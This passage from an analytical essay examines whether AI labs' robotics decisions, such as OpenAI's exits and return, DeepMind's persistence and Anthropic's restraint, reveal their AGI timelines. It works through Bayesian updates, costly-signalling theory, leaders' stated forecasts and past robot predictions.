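If Unitree, Tesla or others are expanding production anyway, the lab could buy robots when its software is ready instead of owning a factory. But every other lab might want robots at the same time. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, about six weeks. He leaves out installation, repairs and supervision, but even a payback period of a year would attract a rush of buyers. He expects investors to bid up machinery prices and construction wages. A lab could protect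 itself by reserving part of a manufacturer's future output. A reservation costs less than a factory and is easier to sell if *T* slips.

Companies in China would have an advantage in such a rush, because they can build factories quickly near their suppliers. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether a country could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. Similarly, a lab with the best model could fall behind in industry if it had nobody to make its robots.

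### Which parts can wait?

A lab that automates AI research first can leave most work on robot control software for later. Automated researchers would probably replace much of the code people write now, and a lab can copy a better policy to every compatible robot in a day. Recordings of robots at work may stay useful longer, especially those that include force and touch.

Manufacturing is harder to postpone, but that alone doesn't justify rushing to mass-produce today's humanoids. If Amodei is right that AI will design much better robots, a production line built around a current hand design could be obsolete before it pays for itself. Binder adds that future robots needn't look human, since a factory could mount tools directly on an arm instead of giving it fingers to hold them.

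The safest things to start on early are those that almost any robot design would need: reducers and motors, power supplies, buildings with permits, and people who know how to run a production line. Robots also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that costs fall 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. Raising output from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes about ten doublings, which would cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $11,000 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Automated researchers might reduce the number of doublings needed to reach that cost, but manufacturers would still have to build the robots.

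## What does robotics spending reveal about a lab's timelines?

Whether a lab should start a robot factory early depends on when it expects AI to automate research. But a lab's spending on robots doesn't reliably reveal its timelines, its beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive, because the same spending fits opposite beliefs. A lab may build robots because it thinks machines can nearly think and will need bodies next, or because it expects AGI to be far off and has time for a slow project. Another may have no robots because it is hurrying towards AGI, or because it thinks AI is many years from being able to control one.

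### Who draws which conclusion?

*Bye Bye Bots*, *DeepLearning.AI*'s report on OpenAI's first exit from robotics, summed it up as "OpenAI quit robotics to focus on AGI". 宋 attributes both exits and the closure of Sora to OpenAI's habit of folding a team into its main work once it decides that the team's project is no longer the shortest path to AGI, or that general models will soon do the same job. On this reading, leaving robotics suggests that a lab expects AGI soon.

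*OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) says that OpenAI's return to robotics could bring it close to AGI, partly because robots would supply real-time data. If leaving robotics and returning to it can both be read as signs that AGI is near, neither is much evidence of a lab's timelines.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) treats robotics work as evidence of long timelines. People can learn to teleoperate today's robots usefully with very little training, so he argues that the hardware is good enough and that robots mainly lack a learner as quick as a person. A lab close to creating such a learner could simply give it a robot. In his view, training robots in a thousand homes to pick up dishes makes sense only if no such learner is coming soon. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two.

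Patel considers two replies. The first is that labs need to train models on many separate skills to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how AI can learn like a person. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. The second is that teaching a skill once and copying it is more efficient than having every copy learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but argues that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace.

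The second reply works better for robots than Patel allows, because many shirts fold the same way in every home. Recordings are also a cheap hedge. At $20 an hour, 100 data collectors, about as many as OpenAI had, would earn

100 × 2,000 hours × $20 = $4 million a year

A year's recordings would be worth collecting even if OpenAI thought there was a 90% chance that a model that learns better would make them useless, as long as they would otherwise be worth more than $40 million. Also, since September, general models have controlled robots in tests they weren't trained for, so part of what Patel found missing in 2025 now exists.

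Low spending on computing power has been taken as a sign of long timelines. In February 2026 Patel told Dario Amodei that Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He suggested that its plans would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, arguing that a company that buys computers on the assumption that the geniuses will arrive in mid-2027 goes bankrupt if they arrive in mid-2028, so even a confident lab has to limit its spending. Building a robot factory too early would be worse than building a data centre too early, because a data centre can serve today's customers.

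### How far should one decision move a belief?

A decision is evidence about timelines only if it is more likely under one belief than under another. Let *A* be the decision, "short" mean that a lab's leaders expect AGI by 2030, say, and "long" mean that they expect it later. Bayes' rule gives

odds of short timelines after *A* = odds before × P(*A* | short) / P(*A* | long)

Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of dissolving its robotics team if its timelines are short and a 40% chance if they are long. Someone who thought the lab was 50% likely to have short timelines should raise that estimate to only 60% after learning that it dissolved the team.

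Other explanations make the change smaller still. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the company has to cut costs and would dissolve the team whatever its leaders believed. The two probabilities become

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

and the belief moves from 50% to 53%.

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Six independent decisions, each as informative as the one in the first example, would raise a probability of 50% to 92%. But a lab's decisions are rarely independent. A company might dissolve a robotics team, close its data laboratory and withdraw its job advertisements after a single budget meeting, and an outsider should count these three decisions as roughly one signal.

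### What the labs' decisions suggest

Wojciech Zaremba's explanation for OpenAI's exit from robotics in 2020 concerned the route to AGI rather than its date. OpenAI was also too small at the time to pursue everything it wanted to. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, names three foundations of AGI, none of which requires a robot: the transformer (the design behind today's language models), large-scale pre-training, and reasoning. McGrew also thinks the fundamentals that will shape the next decade and more are already in place. A lab could share this view and drop robotics whether it expected AGI in three years or fifteen.

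The 2026 reorganisation is harder to interpret because OpenAI dissolved the team only 166 days after announcing it. If starting the team signalled long timelines and dissolving it signalled short ones, OpenAI's leaders would have had to change their minds about AGI in under six months. A simpler explanation is that they changed their minds about how to control robots, since GPT-6 Astra came out in between. The June announcement may also have been partly a recruiting effort, because it came with 19 vacancies.

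The planned share offering is a good rival explanation for the dissolution. But in September Altman called an offering "ill-timed" because of safety concerns and said it wouldn't happen before 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). This reduced the immediate pressure on OpenAI, although investors in a 2027 offering would still look closely at its 2026 losses.

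Google DeepMind's persistence has at least three explanations that don't involve timelines: its parent company can afford it, robots are a hedge in case language models stall, and rivals are expanding. 宋's list of what other companies did during OpenAI's 166 days includes the robot maker NEURA announcing up to $1.4 billion of funding and Figure agreeing its large computing deal. When a whole industry expands at once, competition and readily available funding are more likely causes than each company's private view of AGI.

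Anthropic's restraint fits what its leaders say about timelines. Co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that even if AI were building itself, AI companies would still be needed to steer it into difficult fields such as biology, medicine and robotics. On that view, robotics is a place to use powerful AI once it exists. But Amodei gave Patel practical reasons for some of the company's choices. He said Anthropic launched a coding product because its own programmers already used it every day, and didn't start a pharmaceutical company because it had none of the necessary resources. He wasn't talking about robots, but the same reasoning may apply, since Anthropic has no robot factory and most software companies don't build robots, whatever they believe about AGI.

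The probabilities below are rough guesses that take these explanations into account.

| Decision | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if long | A 50% belief in short timelines becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaves robotics in 2020 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| OpenAI dissolves its team in 2026 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |
| Google DeepMind keeps working on robots | 0.7 | 0.8 | 47% |
| Anthropic builds no robots | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |

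Other probabilities would also be reasonable, but changing each one by 0.1 in whichever direction changes the result most still leaves every result between 40% and 67%.

Leaders with similar timelines can make opposite decisions about robots. Altman said in July that AGI was very close. Amodei said in February that a country of geniuses could arrive "in one to two years" (Fortune, 2026). Yet OpenAI is designing a humanoid and Anthropic isn't. Elon Musk has a reason to build robots whatever his timeline, because his pay depends partly on delivering a million of them.

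### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

Political scientists study a similar problem, which is when one government should believe another. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies them to AI policy:

- Someone who ties their hands makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
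- Sunk costs are built into the commitment from the start.
- Instalment costs fall due later, for as long as the commitment lasts.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the payer can offset them over time.

In Quek's experiments, all four could make a signal more credible when the costs were high. Reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Labs aren't usually trying to convince anyone of their timelines when they hire a gear designer, so the theory fits them loosely. It still helps to rank the evidence:

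| Evidence | What it costs | How a lab can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Almost nothing, unless people hold the speaker to it | Give another interview |
| Job advertisement | A little of the recruiters' time | Withdraw it |
| Research team | Millions of dollars a year or more | Move the researchers to other work within months |
| Supply contract | Often hundreds of millions, paid over several years | Renegotiate or pay a penalty |
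| Factory | A large sum at the start, then upkeep | Sell or convert it, probably at a loss |

Job advertisements cost little, but they are informative because a company that misleads applicants ends up interviewing the wrong people. Humanoid Guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the robot's design or first use. But OpenAI's advertisements for people to develop actuators, the motorised parts that move the joints, suggested that it was taking manufacturing seriously. A robotics research team is weaker evidence than its payroll suggests, because many of the same people can work on general models.

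Signals near the bottom of the table are good evidence that a company wants robots, but not necessarily better evidence of when it expects AGI. A lab that expects AGI in 2029 might start building a robot factory now because factories take years to build, but a carmaker that never thinks about AGI might do the same to make up for falling car sales.

A contract would be stronger evidence of a lab's timelines if it paid off only around a particular date. Suppose a lab ordered motors for 100,000 robots, for delivery in 2029, with a heavy penalty for cancelling. The lab would have to be fairly confident of having good robot software by then. If it also expected general models to supply that software, the delivery date would suggest when it expected those models. OpenAI plans to choose suppliers in 2027, and the size and timing of its orders would be better evidence of its timelines than either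 of its exits.

### How do dates for robots compare with dates for AGI?

A lab's leaders also state their timelines directly. These are the dates that Altman and Amodei have given:

| | Powerful AI | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and OpenAI | Fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 | First demonstration in 2027; a "ChatGPT moment" between mid-2028 and mid-2029; robots in the streets a few years beyond 2027 |
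| Amodei | Country of geniuses between early 2027 and early 2028 | One or two years later, so between early 2028 and early 2030 |

The March 2028 date comes from an OpenAI broadcast described by Okonkwo, in *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*.

Both leaders expect powerful AI before robots are common. OpenAI's robot demonstration would come before its automated researcher, but it would need only one robot that works during the event. Neither leader's dates suggest that a lab must master robotics to reach AGI.

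Amodei also expects robots roughly one to three years after powerful AI. Someone who thought robots needed decades of separate research would give a much later date. Because Amodei's robot date depends on his date for powerful AI, a five-year delay in powerful AI would delay the robots by five years too. The robot date therefore adds almost no independent information about his timelines.

The extra year or two for robots could be mostly the time customers need to buy and install them, which may have little to do with robotics itself. Amodei told Patel that robotics, like everything else, would spread through the economy extremely fast but "not infinitely fast". For AI in general, he expects trillions of dollars in revenue to follow the country of geniuses by one or two years, or possibly five.

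Expecting robots to take a long time doesn't imply expecting AGI to take a long time. In Asterisk's debate about when AI will no longer need people, Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Timothy B. Lee's median is 50 years, and he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. Lee bases this on his reporting about driverless cars and pavement delivery robots, which "always take longer than you think they will". Someone could accept his argument and still expect AI to outdo people at office work by 2028.

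### How good have past robot forecasts been?

Lee has history on his side, though the record includes forecasts whose dates haven't passed yet:

| Forecast | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A real market for personal robots in ten years (1983) | A Wall Street analyst | Wrong |
| A robot in every Korean household by 2020 (2005) | South Korea's information minister | Wrong |
| People can probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years" (2022) | Musk | None delivered to customers; the period ends in 2027 |
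| About 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 (January 2025) | Musk | Missed by a wide margin |
| Robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027 (June 2025) | Altman | Arguably met early, because it was so vague |

Fortune (2025) reports Musk's 2022 forecast, and TechRadar quotes Altman's. If Tesla keeps to its current plan, the first outside customers will get an Optimus around the end of 2027, at about the late end of Musk's range. His one-year production target was much less accurate than his five-year forecast, so a forecast isn't necessarily more reliable because its date is closer.

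Altman's forecast of robots that can do tasks in the real world is too easy to meet, since Walden's robots were already loading car parts in a Toyota plant in February 2026. Altman's newer dates are more useful because readers can check whether a public demonstration happens in 2027.

Driverless cars are a better guide to how long a promising machine takes to become common. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and had a prototype by 2014. In December 2025, Fortune found Waymo's cars constantly carrying passengers near Google's headquarters, 16 years after the project started and 11 after the prototype. An 11-year delay after a 2027 demonstration would put OpenAI's robots in ordinary use in 2038. General-purpose robots could arrive sooner because they start with much better AI, and a laundry-folding robot is less likely than a car to kill someone. Sergey Levine, a robotics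 researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said on Patel's podcast that home robots were about five years away, according to StationLM's summary.

The record of robot predictions probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were, because people enjoy collecting failed predictions. Many forecasters also had something to sell, so the dates they gave may reflect what investors or recruits wanted to hear as much as what they believed themselves.

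Slow progress in robotics is also not a reliable sign of slow progress in AI. Patel observes that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Google's driverless-car project was 13 years old when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and its slow progress had not indicated how quickly language models would improve.
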